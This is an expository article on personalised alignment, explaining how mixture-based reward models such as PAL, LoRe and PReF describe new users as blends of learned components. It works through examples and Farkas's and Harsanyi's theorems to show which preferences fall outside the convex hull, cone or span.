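# Values outside the convex hull of the training population

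## What does it mean to describe a person as a mixture of other people?

Personalised alignment is the branch of machine learning that adapts an AI system to the preferences of individual users. Very few users supply enough information for a system to learn their preferences from scratch, so many methods also use data from other people. They learn a small number of typical preference patterns from a large group and describe each new user as a blend of them, such as 60% of one pattern, 30% of another and 10% of a third. The set of all possible blends is called the convex hull of the patterns. If a person's preferences lie outside the hull, the system cannot describe them accurately, however many questions the person answers.

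### From choices to rewards

Systems of this kind learn mostly from comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model to give preferred responses higher scores. The reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added so that it outputs a single number instead of text.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

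P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the person picks A is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference between scores matters (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this penalty, so after a surprising choice the two scores shift to make that choice more probable.

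Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward to train a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, whose strength is usually written β, keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the optimiser would exploit errors in the reward model, which is only a proxy for what people want. RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow a model's initial training on web text. According to Lambert, it mainly shapes the style of a model's language and the subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People can reasonably differ on these matters.

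### What a shared reward loses

The standard method pools everyone's comparisons and trains one reward model on them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback (2024)* states the assumption behind this method, which is that there is a single true reward and people's choices reflect it with some noise. If raters want different things, the fitting procedure settles their disagreement by a rule that nobody chose.

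Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A and 20% prefer B. A Bradley–Terry reward model can record those four-to-one odds quite accurately, as a score difference of about 1.39 (the natural log of 4). The reinforcement learning step then exaggerates the split by dividing that difference by β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out the result for β = 0.1, at the mild end of the range developers typically use. The odds are raised to the tenth power, to about a million to one, so a language model that was equally likely to produce either response now produces A 99.9999% of the time. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves more generally that RLHF with a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences, and illustrates this with a minority group whose preferences are lost completely.

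Slocum and colleagues propose a modified training objective that can restore the 80/20 split in the model's outputs. This adds variety, but a person in the minority would still receive the majority's answer four times in five. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a 51/49 split. A system that ignores who is asking can give everyone the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or sample in proportion, which leaves all of them unhappy about half the time. A system with information about the user can do better than either. Pooling discards that information. The shared reward may reflect the size of the minority on each question, but not which people were in it.

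### Why not one model per person?

A separate reward model for each user would solve this, but few people would supply enough comparisons to train one. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for its reward model. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had a median of only 15 comparisons per person to test their predictions on from PRISM, a dataset of value-laden conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Their sample from Community Alignment, a five-country study with 15,000 participants, had a median of 225 per person, but only after they dropped everyone with fewer than 50.

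In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe each person's preferences as a weighted sum of a few basic sets of preferences, an idea borrowed from recommender systems. They object that the shortcut of sorting people by age, country or personality and training a model for each group can miss the variation inside each group. The data can be pictured as a table with a row for every person and a column for every possible response, in which each person has filled in only a few cells. If weighted sums of a few basic rows are enough to rebuild all the others, the system can learn those basic rows from everybody's data together. It then needs to learn only the weights for each new person.

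Sharing patterns across people can greatly reduce the number of comparisons each person must answer. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a framework for personalised reward models from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proves a bound for a simplified version of its method. Without sharing, the number of comparisons per person grows with D, the length of the numerical description of a response, which is often in the hundreds or thousands. With K shared patterns, it grows with K, which may be two or five. The theorem requires many people, on the order of D squared.

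Keeping K small also makes the approach more practical. *PAL* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, found that newcomers had to answer more comparisons as the number of patterns rose, since each pattern adds a weight to estimate. But a small K limits how many kinds of people the approach can describe.

### The triangle

A feature vector is a list of numbers that record properties of a response. It might record two features, how much detail the response gives and how much humour it contains. Two numbers then describe a person, the value they place on each feature, and the reward for a response is the sum of each feature multiplied by its value. For someone with values (2, 1.5), a unit of detail adds 2 to the reward and a unit of humour adds 1.5. Barreto and colleagues build their reward model this way, except that the features are learned in training and nobody has to name them.

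A prototype is a learned typical user, and it need not match any real individual. This example has three prototypes. P is at (3, 1) and cares mostly about detail, Q is at (1, 3) and cares mostly about humour, and R is at (1, 1) and cares mildly about both. Whatever a method mixes to describe a person is called a component. Here the components are prototypes, while in other methods they are basis reward functions, expert models or whole fine-tuned language models.

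Simplex weights are mixing weights that are all non-negative and sum to one, like the shares of a pie. Half of P with a quarter each of Q and R gives (2, 1.5). Every possible choice of simplex weights gives a point on or inside the triangle with corners P, Q and R, and that triangle is the convex hull. Looser rules on the weights reach further:

| Set | Weights allowed | In the picture | Example |
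|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Non-negative, summing to one | The triangle PQR | (2, 1.5) |
| Cone | Non-negative, any total | The wedge from the origin between the lines through P and Q | (6, 4.5) |
| Span | Positive or negative, any total | The whole plane | (−1, 2) |

The person at (6, 4.5) is outside the triangle but ranks all responses exactly as the person at (2, 1.5) does. The only difference is that their reward differences are three times as large, so when the person at (2, 1.5) picks the better response with probability 0.73, the person at (6, 4.5) picks it with probability 0.95. Under this kind of reward, every ranking in the cone also occurs somewhere in the hull.

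The person at (−1, 2) likes humour and dislikes detail. P, Q and R all value detail, so no blend of them with non-negative weights can count detail against a response. If weights can be negative, a blend of minus one of P, plus half of Q, plus one and a half of R matches this person's values. Someone who cares about a property that neither axis records, such as whether an answer respects a religious rule, lies outside even the span.

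A two-dimensional drawing makes the method look more capable than it is, because three prototypes can span the whole plane. In the experiments of Eldagla and colleagues, each response has 4,096 coordinates, and the largest model has 20 components. Those components span a subspace of at most 20 dimensions, and their convex hull is a bounded region within that subspace.

Chen and colleagues use simplex weights, and they acknowledge in their conclusions that a fixed set of prototypes "will not generalize to new users who fall outside the convex hull". They suggest a system that keeps learning new prototypes as people arrive, but leave it to future work. Their simulations placed every artificial user inside the hull of the true prototypes, so we can learn little from them about how serious the limitation is. This was a reasonable way to check whether the method recovers blends when they exist,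 but it didn't test how often real people are blends.

### Who sets the corners

The training population consists of the people whose choices or ratings were used to learn the components. This group is much narrower than the public, or even than a system's users. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models, working under contracts and detailed instructions. Some projects deliberately narrow the group further. *PAL* cites a well-known dataset of summary comparisons whose makers kept only labellers who agreed sufficiently with the researchers' own answers. In the training set of Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of choices between generated images, people who judged the same pair of images agreed 94% of the time. *PAL* suggests that the written rubric may explain this agreement, because people who apply a rubric reveal the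 preferences written into it more than their own.

A mixture may also describe people in the training population poorly. During training, a method like PAL assigns simplex weights to everyone, so each person's description is always inside the hull. Their actual preferences may still lie outside it, particularly when a few prototypes have to represent thousands of people.

In other systems designers pick the components by hand. They might train one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, on separate datasets, and let users choose the balance. Rewarded soups also start from designer-chosen rewards, and average the parameters of models fine-tuned on each. With two components the hull is a line segment, and users can only choose points along it. Chen and colleagues fairly criticise this approach because people's preferences are more complex than any designer's list of axes, but learning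 the components only shifts the decision to whoever recruits the raters and sets K. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that no reweighting can recover a perspective missing from the components, whether those are hand-picked or learned. They add that raters cannot choose a view that nobody put among the candidate responses, so even a varied group of raters can produce data that covers a narrow range of views.

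### Three ways to fail a person

When a personalised system keeps giving someone the wrong answers, their position relative to the hull is only one possible reason.

A preference may be inexpressible, meaning that no permitted weights describe it. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with 60 artificial users who had directly opposed tastes. LoRe, which uses simplex weights, predicted their choices with 51% accuracy when it had one component, no better than chance. A single component gives every user the same reward, so the model could not represent opposed tastes, and more data would not have helped. A rival method with signed weights reached 89% with one component. LoRe matched it with two components, because it could then learn a direction and its opposite.

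Alternatively, a mixture may be able to express the person's preference, but the system fails to find the right weights because the person has answered too few questions or given noisy answers. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal weights for newcomers from Community Alignment using five comparisons each, predictions were about one percentage point worse than when everyone was treated as the average user. With more comparisons, the two methods performed about equally well.

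That second result is harder to interpret. The weights could be negative, so the model could reverse a learned component for a given person, yet across the whole sample the personal terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Lack of data doesn't fully explain this, at least for strong preferences, because the same number of comparisons per person raised accuracy from 54% to 83% when the researchers planted an artificial preference in PRISM. These people may have differed little on the questions they saw, or their differences may have been too faint to detect or outside the span of the learned components.

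Finally, the system may have learned the preference well but its developer decided not to act on it. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety alongside the learned ones. A developer who then fixed the weight on safety for everybody would override any user who places a low or negative value on it, even if the system predicted that user's choices perfectly.

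The user sees the same thing in each case, but the remedies differ. If the model has learned a preference badly, more comparisons from the same person can correct it. If the mixture can't express the preference, more comparisons won't help, and the model needs a new component or a looser rule on the weights. Neither of those changes helps when the developer is deliberately withholding what the person prefers, because the reward model already predicts their choice and a policy prevents the system from acting on it.

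## How do prototype and shared-basis models fit a new user?

Developers first learn the components from the training population and freeze them. To fit a new user, they ask the person to compare a few pairs of responses, then search for the weights that best predict the answers, a process called few-shot adaptation. Methods differ mainly in the weights they allow, and this determines which new users they can describe.

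### PAL, step by step

A language model can turn any prompt or response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. *PAL* adds a small neural network, f, shared by all users, that maps embeddings into a space where responses that people find similar lie close together. The method has two versions, which represent a person's taste differently.

PAL-A uses the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. Each person has an ideal response and prefers whichever of two responses is nearer to it. The K prototypes p₁ to p_K are ideal points too, and a person's own ideal point a is a blend of them with simplex weights w₁ to w_K:

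a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

P(A preferred to B) = h(‖f(B) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a)‖²)

The double bars stand for distance, so the expression in brackets is positive when A is nearer to the ideal point. A function h, such as the Bradley–Terry curve, turns this difference into a probability.

Suppose that only the length of a summary matters and that f changes nothing. One prototype wants 50 words and the other wants 150. A person with weights 0.3 and 0.7 wants 120 words, so they prefer a summary of 110 words to one of 160. Someone who wants 250 words lies outside the hull, and the closest the model can get is 150. It will wrongly predict that this person prefers 160 words to 240. With the linear rewards of the triangle example, someone who cared three times as much about everything still ranked all responses the same way. Moving an ideal point outward can change the ranking, because it changes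 which responses are near that point.

In practice f affects which people PAL-A can describe. PAL-A blends the prototypes first and then applies f, so a nonlinear f can bend the flat hull that the blends form in the original space. For example, suppose f maps a number t to the pair (t, t²). Prototypes at 0 and 2 map to (0, 0) and (2, 4). Their equal blend is 1, which maps to (1, 1), whereas the midpoint between the mapped prototypes is (1, 2). The people PAL-A can describe therefore lie on a curve between the mapped prototypes, and it cannot represent some points on the straight line between them. Bending the hull adds no dimensions, so three prototypes give at most a curved triangular sheet, however many dimensions the mapped space has.

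PAL-B replaces the ideal point with a preference mapping, a function that takes a prompt and returns the direction in which responses to it get better. Each prototype has its own mapping g, and a person's mapping z is a blend of these:

z(prompt) = w₁g₁(prompt) + … + w_K g_K(prompt)

reward = f(response) · z(prompt)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For any given prompt, the reachable set is now an ordinary flat hull because the blending comes last. *PAL* recommends this version as the default because PAL-A can take extra engineering effort to train well.

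PAL-B predicts less decisive choices for people who fall between prototypes, because every prototype's direction has length one and blending different directions gives a shorter one. An equal blend of two directions at right angles has length 0.71. An equal blend of two opposite directions has length zero, so every response gets the same reward. If one prototype represents a preference for long summaries and the other a preference for short ones, PAL-B can represent the person halfway between them only as indifferent to length, whereas PAL-A could represent that person as firmly preferring a medium-length summary.

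Training starts with random values for the mapping, the prototypes and each person's weights. Each step takes a small random batch of comparisons from different people, predicts each choice by blending the prototypes with that person's current weights, and adjusts all three components together to reduce the error. The softmax function keeps each person's weights on the simplex by exponentiating K unrestricted numbers and dividing each result by their sum. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a person can get arbitrarily close to a corner of the hull but can't reach it. Developers choose the K that best predicts held-out comparisons.

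The program gives a new user K random weights and runs the same procedure, changing only those weights. Before the user has answered anything, the developer can use the average weights of all seen users instead.

### Looser and tighter rules for the weights

LoRe also uses simplex weights, and its components are basis reward functions that each score a response. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of this design. In training, LoRe averages the prediction error within each person before summing across people, so everyone has equal influence on the components. PAL instead sums the error over all comparisons, so a rater who answered a thousand questions has a hundred times as much influence on the prototypes as one who answered ten.

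With enough components, simplex weights can include everyone in the training population. LoRe doesn't limit the size of its basis functions, so training can push the corners outward until the hull contains everyone. It takes two corners to enclose people who differ along a line, three for people who differ across a plane, and so on. This is why LoRe needed two components for the opposed tastes that Eldagla and colleagues simulated. But the training objective doesn't reward pushing the corners out further than the training population requires, so a new user with more extreme tastes may fall outside the hull.

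*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) introduces PReF, a method that drops the simplex constraint on the weights. The weight on each base reward function can be any real number, so the reachable set is the span of those functions. The only restraint is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which discourages extreme values without forbidding them.

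The penalty is there because training was unstable without it. With signed weights, one can remix the base functions and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any predicted choice. The simplest way is to double all the functions and halve all the weights. The penalty fixes the scale, and a rough factorisation of the table of users and answers gives training a sensible starting point. It's still risky to read a single base function as "the humour component", since a different mix of the functions could fit the choices just as well.

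PReF also chooses each new question by finding the pair of responses whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain given the user's answers so far. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to fit a new user, and that in a test with real users the personalised responses beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. However, PReF measures uncertainty only about the weights on existing base functions, so its selection method does not favour questions about a property that none of those functions track.

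The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues, which the triangle example followed, has nearly the same form and sets no limit on the sign or size of a person's values. Fitting a new user is ordinary logistic regression, so the search can't get stuck at a false optimum. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also allows either sign but caps the length of each person's vector of values at a constant, B, so the people it can describe fill a ball inside the span. The cap limits how strong a preference can be but leaves every direction open, so it excludes no ranking that the span contains.

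Papers sometimes misdescribe whether these methods restrict their weights to the simplex. Barreto and colleagues write that LoRe and PReF propose the same architecture as their own, although LoRe restricts its weights to the simplex. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) make the opposite error in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, where they give PReF simplex weights that the PReF paper doesn't impose.

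Lee and colleagues also restrict the weights to the simplex, but they find them differently. A neural network takes a new user's past choices and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over a preference space, which is wide when the choices are few or inconsistent. Each of the K components also has a distribution in this space. The program measures the distance from the user to each component and applies softmax to the results, so that nearer components get more weight. This requires one pass through the network and no search.

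The method also moves its training predictions closer to 50% when the components' scores differ. For example, a person might have equal weights on two components, where one scores response A 3 points above B and the other scores B 1 point above A. On average, A scores 1 point higher, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the person chooses A. The correction lowers this to about 65%.

This caution may not help someone outside the hull. If every component favours A by the same amount, the correction is zero, even when the newcomer strongly prefers B. Softmax also discards the person's overall distance from the components. Adding the same amount to all K distances leaves the weights unchanged, so someone far from every component can get the same weights as someone in the middle of them.

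### Assigning people to types

Other methods assume that the population consists of a few types and try to identify each person's type instead of blending components. *MaxMin-RLHF* alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each reward model on the people assigned to it. In a simulation with 60 training users from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. With K reward models, the reachable set is K separate points. The method then trains one language model to serve the worst-off group as well as possible, so it doesn't use the types to give each person a personal model.

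*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses a softer version called EM-DPO, which trains a separate language model for each type. Each person gets K numbers that look like simplex weights, but a value of 0.6 means a 60% probability that the person belongs entirely to that type. As the person answers more questions, the probabilities tend to settle on a single type, even if the person really is a blend. If two types start with even odds, and one gives each of the person's choices a probability of 0.7 while the other gives it 0.5, then after 20 choices the odds favour the first type by more than 800 to one.

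The types can also be impossible to recover from the data. Chidambaram and colleagues prove, for linear rewards, that if each person compares only one pair of responses, the mix of preferences in the population can't be identified, however many people take part. For example, a 50/50 result on a question could come from two opposed camps or from a crowd of people who don't care. If each person picks a favourite from three responses instead, the mix becomes identifiable.

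*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes mainly to find similar people. The system writes a description of each user's preferences, groups the descriptions into clusters and refines the cluster centres using the users' past choices. For a new user, it finds the nearest centre and then the most similar users in that cluster. A language model scores each response several times using the new user's history and several times using the similar users' histories. The final score is the sum of the two sets' averages.

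A new user's written description can convey an unusual preference, so this system doesn't confine users to the convex hull of the prototypes. But it gives the neighbours' scores as much weight as the user's own. If the user's scores favour A by two points and the neighbours' scores favour B by three, the system picks B.

| Method | What it mixes | Rule for the weights | Whom it can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
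| PAL-A | Prototype ideal points | Simplex | A hull that the mapping may bend |
| PAL-B | Prototype preference mappings | Simplex | The convex hull, for each prompt |
| LoRe | Basis reward functions | Simplex | The convex hull |
| Variational reward factorization | Basis reward functions | Simplex, set by distance to each component | The convex hull, without its edges |
| PReF | Base reward functions | Any real numbers, with a penalty on large ones | The span |
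| Reward features | Learned features | Any real numbers | The span |
| Park and colleagues | Learned features | Any real numbers, up to a total length B | A ball within the span |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Reward models | All the weight on one | K separate points |
| EM-DPO | Language models, one per type | Probabilities of belonging to each type | K types, with no blends between them |
| P-GenRM | The user's own scores and those of similar users | Two averages, counted equally | No fixed set |

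### What the experiments measured

PAL's best-known result comes from a dataset in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. With two prototypes, PAL-B predicted 92.8% of new choices by seen users and 91.6% of choices by unseen users, after ten comparisons from each unseen user. With a single prototype, accuracy on seen users was about 60%. *PAL* also reports a lead of 36 percentage points on unseen users over an earlier personalised method, but that method treats every unseen user as the same generic user, so it cannot adapt to them.

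The experiment used a version of the dataset in which the workers' choices were relabelled so that summary length decided every answer. The researchers divided the ten most prolific workers into a majority who always prefer the longer summary and a minority who always prefer the shorter one. For the unseen users, they randomly assigned 70% of 31 other workers to the long group and the rest to the short group. Every newcomer therefore had one of two tastes that the model had already learned, and two prototypes were enough to represent both, so nobody in the test could fall outside the hull in any way that mattered. A test of exclusion might train the model on people who like long summaries and then add newcomers who like short ones.

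Results on the workers' real choices are much weaker. Bose and colleagues split 40 of the workers into 20 seen and 20 unseen users and kept their original answers. In their implementation, PAL scored about 64% and LoRe between 65% and 67%. With 150 comparisons per seen user, a single reward model for everyone scored 63.7% overall, so PAL gained less than half a percentage point by personalising. Real people's choices are noisier than a rule about length, and the workers may have agreed about most summaries, so the drop from 92% to 64% doesn't mean that these workers lay outside the hull.

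On the relabelled data, PAL-A reached 90% on seen users but only about 73% on unseen users, and raising the number of comparisons per person from 10 to 100 added just one point. Exclusion from the convex hull is an unlikely cause, because the unseen users had the same two tastes as the seen users, so the weights that worked for one group should have worked for the other. The search for a new user's weights may have got stuck, since it starts from random weights and PAL-A's weights act through a nonlinear mapping. PAL-B is easier to fit because its reward is a weighted sum.

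The other PAL experiments either draw new users from groups already in the training data or include no new users. In one experiment, the researchers added red or blue filters to generated images and created two groups of users, one preferring red and the other blue. PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. In another experiment, each artificial user has one of up to six interests, such as art or mathematics, and the unseen users have the same interests as the seen ones. The main simulation places every user inside the convex hull of the true prototypes.

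Some of the simulations in *PAL* show what happens when the model has too few prototypes. In one, each artificial user belonged to one of three groups. With two prototypes, the model placed one near the first group and the other roughly halfway between the remaining two, so neither of those groups had its own. Accuracy was 72% with one prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three. This is the closest that *PAL* comes to measuring exclusion, but these users' choices were already in the training data, which is why adding a prototype solved the problem.

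LoRe's largest simulation has the same limitation as PAL's, because its unseen users were blends of the same ten reward models as its seen users. Bose and colleagues created 2,000 artificial users, half of them unseen, by combining these models with nonnegative weights that sum to one. LoRe evidently recovers such blends well. In the most diverse setting, it predicted 93.3% of the unseen users' choices after nine comparisons from each, while PAL predicted 86.5%, no better than a single reward model shared by all users.

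Barreto and colleagues set a harder test. Each of their artificial users likes or dislikes each of 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. These users are the corners of a 13-dimensional cube, and no corner is a blend of the others, so a newcomer who doesn't exactly match a rater lies outside the raters' convex hull. But if the raters' tastes vary enough, the hull contains a scaled-down copy of the newcomer that ranks every pair of responses the same way. The experiment therefore tests new combinations of familiar likes and dislikes. The model predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 newcomers after ten comparisons each, and adapted well with 30.

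In their final experiment, the researchers used existing reward models in place of people, so the newcomer wasn't built from the same ingredients as the raters. They trained on all but one of these models and treated the last as the newcomer. The reward-feature model matched or beat a shared reward in most cases. This is encouraging, but each of the reward models standing in for people was an average over many people, and they agreed so often that the researchers kept only the examples on which at least three dissented. Someone with unusual values would probably differ from the crowd more than one of these averages differs from another.

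### What the theorem for new users guarantees

*PAL* also proves a theorem about unseen users, for a version of PAL-A in which the mapping f is linear. Let N be the number of seen users, m the number of comparisons from each person, and D the length of an embedding. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem says that

average error on newcomers − error of the benchmark ≤ √((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

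The first term covers error in the shared mapping and prototypes, which shrinks as more people contribute training data. The second covers error in the newcomer's weights, which shrinks as the newcomer answers more questions.

The benchmark is the best model of the same kind as PAL. It uses the mapping and prototypes that work best across the whole population, and gives each newcomer the best possible simplex weights, as if their preferences were already known. The theorem guarantees that PAL gets close to this benchmark, but not that the benchmark is close to what the newcomer wants.

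The triangle example shows how large that second gap can be, although its rewards are linear and don't use ideal points. For the person at (−1, 2), who liked humour and disliked detail, no blend ranks responses better than Q, the prototype at (1, 3). This person's values and Q's point in directions 45 degrees apart. If the differences between responses are spread evenly in all directions, Q misranks 45/180, or a quarter, of all pairs. A system could therefore match the best simplex-weighted model perfectly and still be wrong about a quarter of this person's choices after thousands of questions.

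The guarantee is also an average over newcomers drawn from the same population as the seen users. If 2% of that population lies far outside the hull, their errors barely change the average. The guarantee doesn't cover newcomers from a different population, such as users in a country where nobody was recruited.

Park and colleagues use a more demanding benchmark, a language model that does well on the newcomer's true reward. They prove that the gap between this model and the one they train for the newcomer closes as the data grow. They assume that every person's true reward is a weighted sum of the shared features, and that the seen users' weights cover every direction in the feature space fairly evenly. Under these assumptions, nobody can have a preference outside the span.

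## Which preferences can no mixture of the components express?

For linear rewards, mixtures with non-negative weights can express every ranking of responses except those that reverse a judgement on which all the components agree. Simple arithmetic shows that a mixture can't reverse such a judgement, and Farkas's lemma (1902) shows that mixtures can express every other ranking.

### Mixing preserves agreement

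Under a linear reward, a comparison between responses A and B depends only on the difference between their feature vectors, d. If A has 0.2 more detail than B and 0.8 more humour, d is (0.2, 0.8). For a person with values θ, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by θ · d, and the person prefers B if this number is negative. A mixture of K components, with values θ₁ to θ_K and weights w₁ to w_K, has the reward difference

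θ · d = w₁(θ₁ · d) + … + w_K(θ_K · d)

Suppose no component scores B above A. Then none of the terms in brackets is negative. None of the weights is negative either, so the total can't be negative, and the mixture doesn't score B above A. Economists call this unanimity condition a Pareto condition. The argument holds whatever the weights add up to, so it covers the whole cone as well as the hull. It uses only the components' scores, so it also works for basis reward functions of any shape, such as those in LoRe.

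Simplex weights add a further limit because they are nonnegative and sum to one. The mixture's reward difference is therefore a weighted average of the components' differences and must lie between the smallest and the largest. Its choice probabilities are bounded in the same way, so if the components' probabilities of choosing A run from 0.50 to 0.73, no mixture of them can reach 0.95.

A single negative weight is enough to break the unanimity condition. Signed mixtures, such as those in PReF, satisfy only the weaker condition that if every component gives A and B equal scores, so does the mixture.

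### Everyone outside the cone rejects an agreement

The converse follows from a lemma by the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas. For any finite set of components and any person with values θ, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some non-negative weights satisfy w₁θ₁ + … + w_Kθ_K = θ.
- Some difference d satisfies θ_k · d ≥ 0 for every component k, and θ · d < 0.

Anyone outside the cone therefore rejects some judgement that no component opposes. One such judgement is d = p − θ, where p is the point of the cone nearest to θ. Adding a little of any component θ_k to p gives another point of the cone, which can't be nearer to θ than p is, so θ_k · d ≥ 0. Scaling p up or down also gives a point of the cone, so p · d = 0. Since θ = p − d, it follows that θ · d = −d · d, which is negative.

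The same construction works for the hull if p is the nearest point of the hull. A person lies outside the hull exactly when their choice probability on some possible comparison falls outside the range of the components' choice probabilities.

The lemma needs finitely many components because an infinite set can generate a cone that is missing part of its boundary. For example, components at (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on have directions that approach (0, 1) but never reach it. A person at (0, 1) is therefore outside the cone, yet rejects nothing on which all the components agree. This case does not arise in real systems, which have finitely many components.

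Components can also be so varied that they share no preference. Non-negative mixtures of (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) cover the whole plane, so no one's preferences fall outside their cone. Covering a space of D features this way takes at least D + 1 components, far more than the 20 in Eldagla and colleagues' largest model.

### Three degrees of being outside

The three cases below use the same two components. The one at (1, 0) puts weight only on detail, and the one at (0, 1) only on humour. The person in the third case also cares about a property that has zero weight in both components, so the components are written as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in that row.

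| Person's values | Position | Revealing difference | Components' probabilities | Person's probability | Random comparisons the best-ranking blend gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Outside the hull, inside the cone | (1, 0) | 0.73 and 0.50 | 0.95 | None |
| (1, −0.5) | Outside the cone, inside the span | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.55 and 0.69 | 0.45 | 14.8% |
| (1, 0, 2) | Outside the span | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.88 | 35.2% |

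The person at (3, 1), like the person at (6, 4.5) in the triangle example, differs from a blend only in intensity. The blend (0.75, 0.25) ranks all responses the same way this person does, but it assigns the revealing difference a probability of only 0.68, and no blend assigns it more than 0.73.

Few-shot adaptation may not find that blend, because it fits choice probabilities rather than rankings. If the differences between responses are small and spread evenly in all directions, the best-fitting blend is the one closest to the person. For the person at (3, 1), that is the corner (1, 0), which matches more of their enthusiasm for detail but gives humour no weight. It would misrank about 10% of random comparisons, although another blend would misrank none. The problem fades when the differences are large, because a misranked pair then worsens the fit much more.

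The person at (1, −0.5) mildly dislikes humour. Both components assign a higher reward to a response with 0.2 more detail and 0.8 more humour, but this person's reward for it is 0.2 lower. The nearest mixture direction, (1, 0), is 26.6 degrees away, which gives an error rate of 26.6/180, or 14.8%. These errors all occur on comparisons where the two components agree. Every mixture satisfies the unanimity condition, so every other mixture makes the same errors, and more data cannot lower the error rate below 14.8%. Signed weights of 1 and −0.5 would eliminate the errors.

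Allowing negative weights doesn't help for the person at (1, 0, 2) either. When two responses differ only in the third feature, both components score them equally, and so does every weighted sum of the components, but the person firmly prefers one. The best weighted sum omits the third feature and gets over a third of random comparisons wrong.

Putting everyone on a common scale removes differences in intensity. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) does this by assuming a "minimal agreement", which is a difference that everybody values at 1. Any weights that reproduce a person's values must then sum to one, so the cone shrinks to the hull. In the example, the shared difference could be one extra unit of both detail and humour. This is worth 1 to each component and 4 to the person at (3, 1), and dividing that person's values by 4 gives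 (0.75, 0.25), which is inside the hull. The person at (1, −0.5) values the same difference at 0.5, and doubling their values gives (2, −1), which is still outside.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists know this result in another form. In 1955, John Harsanyi asked how a social planner should combine the preferences of many individuals. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, it assumes that the individuals and the planner all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which means that they rank lotteries by expected utility. It also assumes that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The planner's utility u must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

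u = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N + b

The weights in this version may be negative. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) explain in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that the indifference condition still allows the planner to prefer the option that everyone else ranks lower. De Meyer and Mongin (1995) write in *A note on affine aggregation* that stronger unanimity conditions restrict the signs of the weights. If the planner must also rank one option at least as high as another whenever all the individuals do, non-negative weights suffice. The indifference condition therefore corresponds to the span, and the stronger condition to the cone.

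The theorem can be applied to personalised models by treating the components as the individuals and a new user as the planner. If the user never goes against a preference that all the components share, the user's preferences must be a non-negative mixture of theirs, even if the user's values have nothing to do with anyone else's. AI alignment researchers usually use the theorem differently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how they cite it to justify an AI system that maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. That argument requires the system to respect unanimous preferences. A new user has no duty to agree with the components, so here the theorem only describes which users have preferences that no mixture can express.

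Harsanyi's use of lotteries matters because a short list of responses may not contain a pair that shows someone's preferences lie outside the hull. Suppose that a terse response is at (0, 0), a detailed one at (3, 1) and a witty one at (2, 3). The person at (1, −0.5) gives them rewards of 0, 2.5 and 0.5. Both components rank the terse response last, and so does this person. A blend of 0.9 detail and 0.1 humour gives rewards of 0, 2.8 and 2.1, so it ranks all three responses in the same order as the person does.

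Another possible choice is between the witty response and a coin flip between the detailed and terse ones. The coin flip has an expected 1.5 units of detail and 0.5 of humour, and the witty response has 2 and 3, so both components score the witty response higher. The person prefers the coin flip, which is worth 1.25 to them, while the witty response is worth only 0.5. Lotteries add comparisons that the responses alone don't provide, and this one shows that the person is outside the cone. De Meyer and Mongin state more generally that the set of score combinations the options can receive must be convex.

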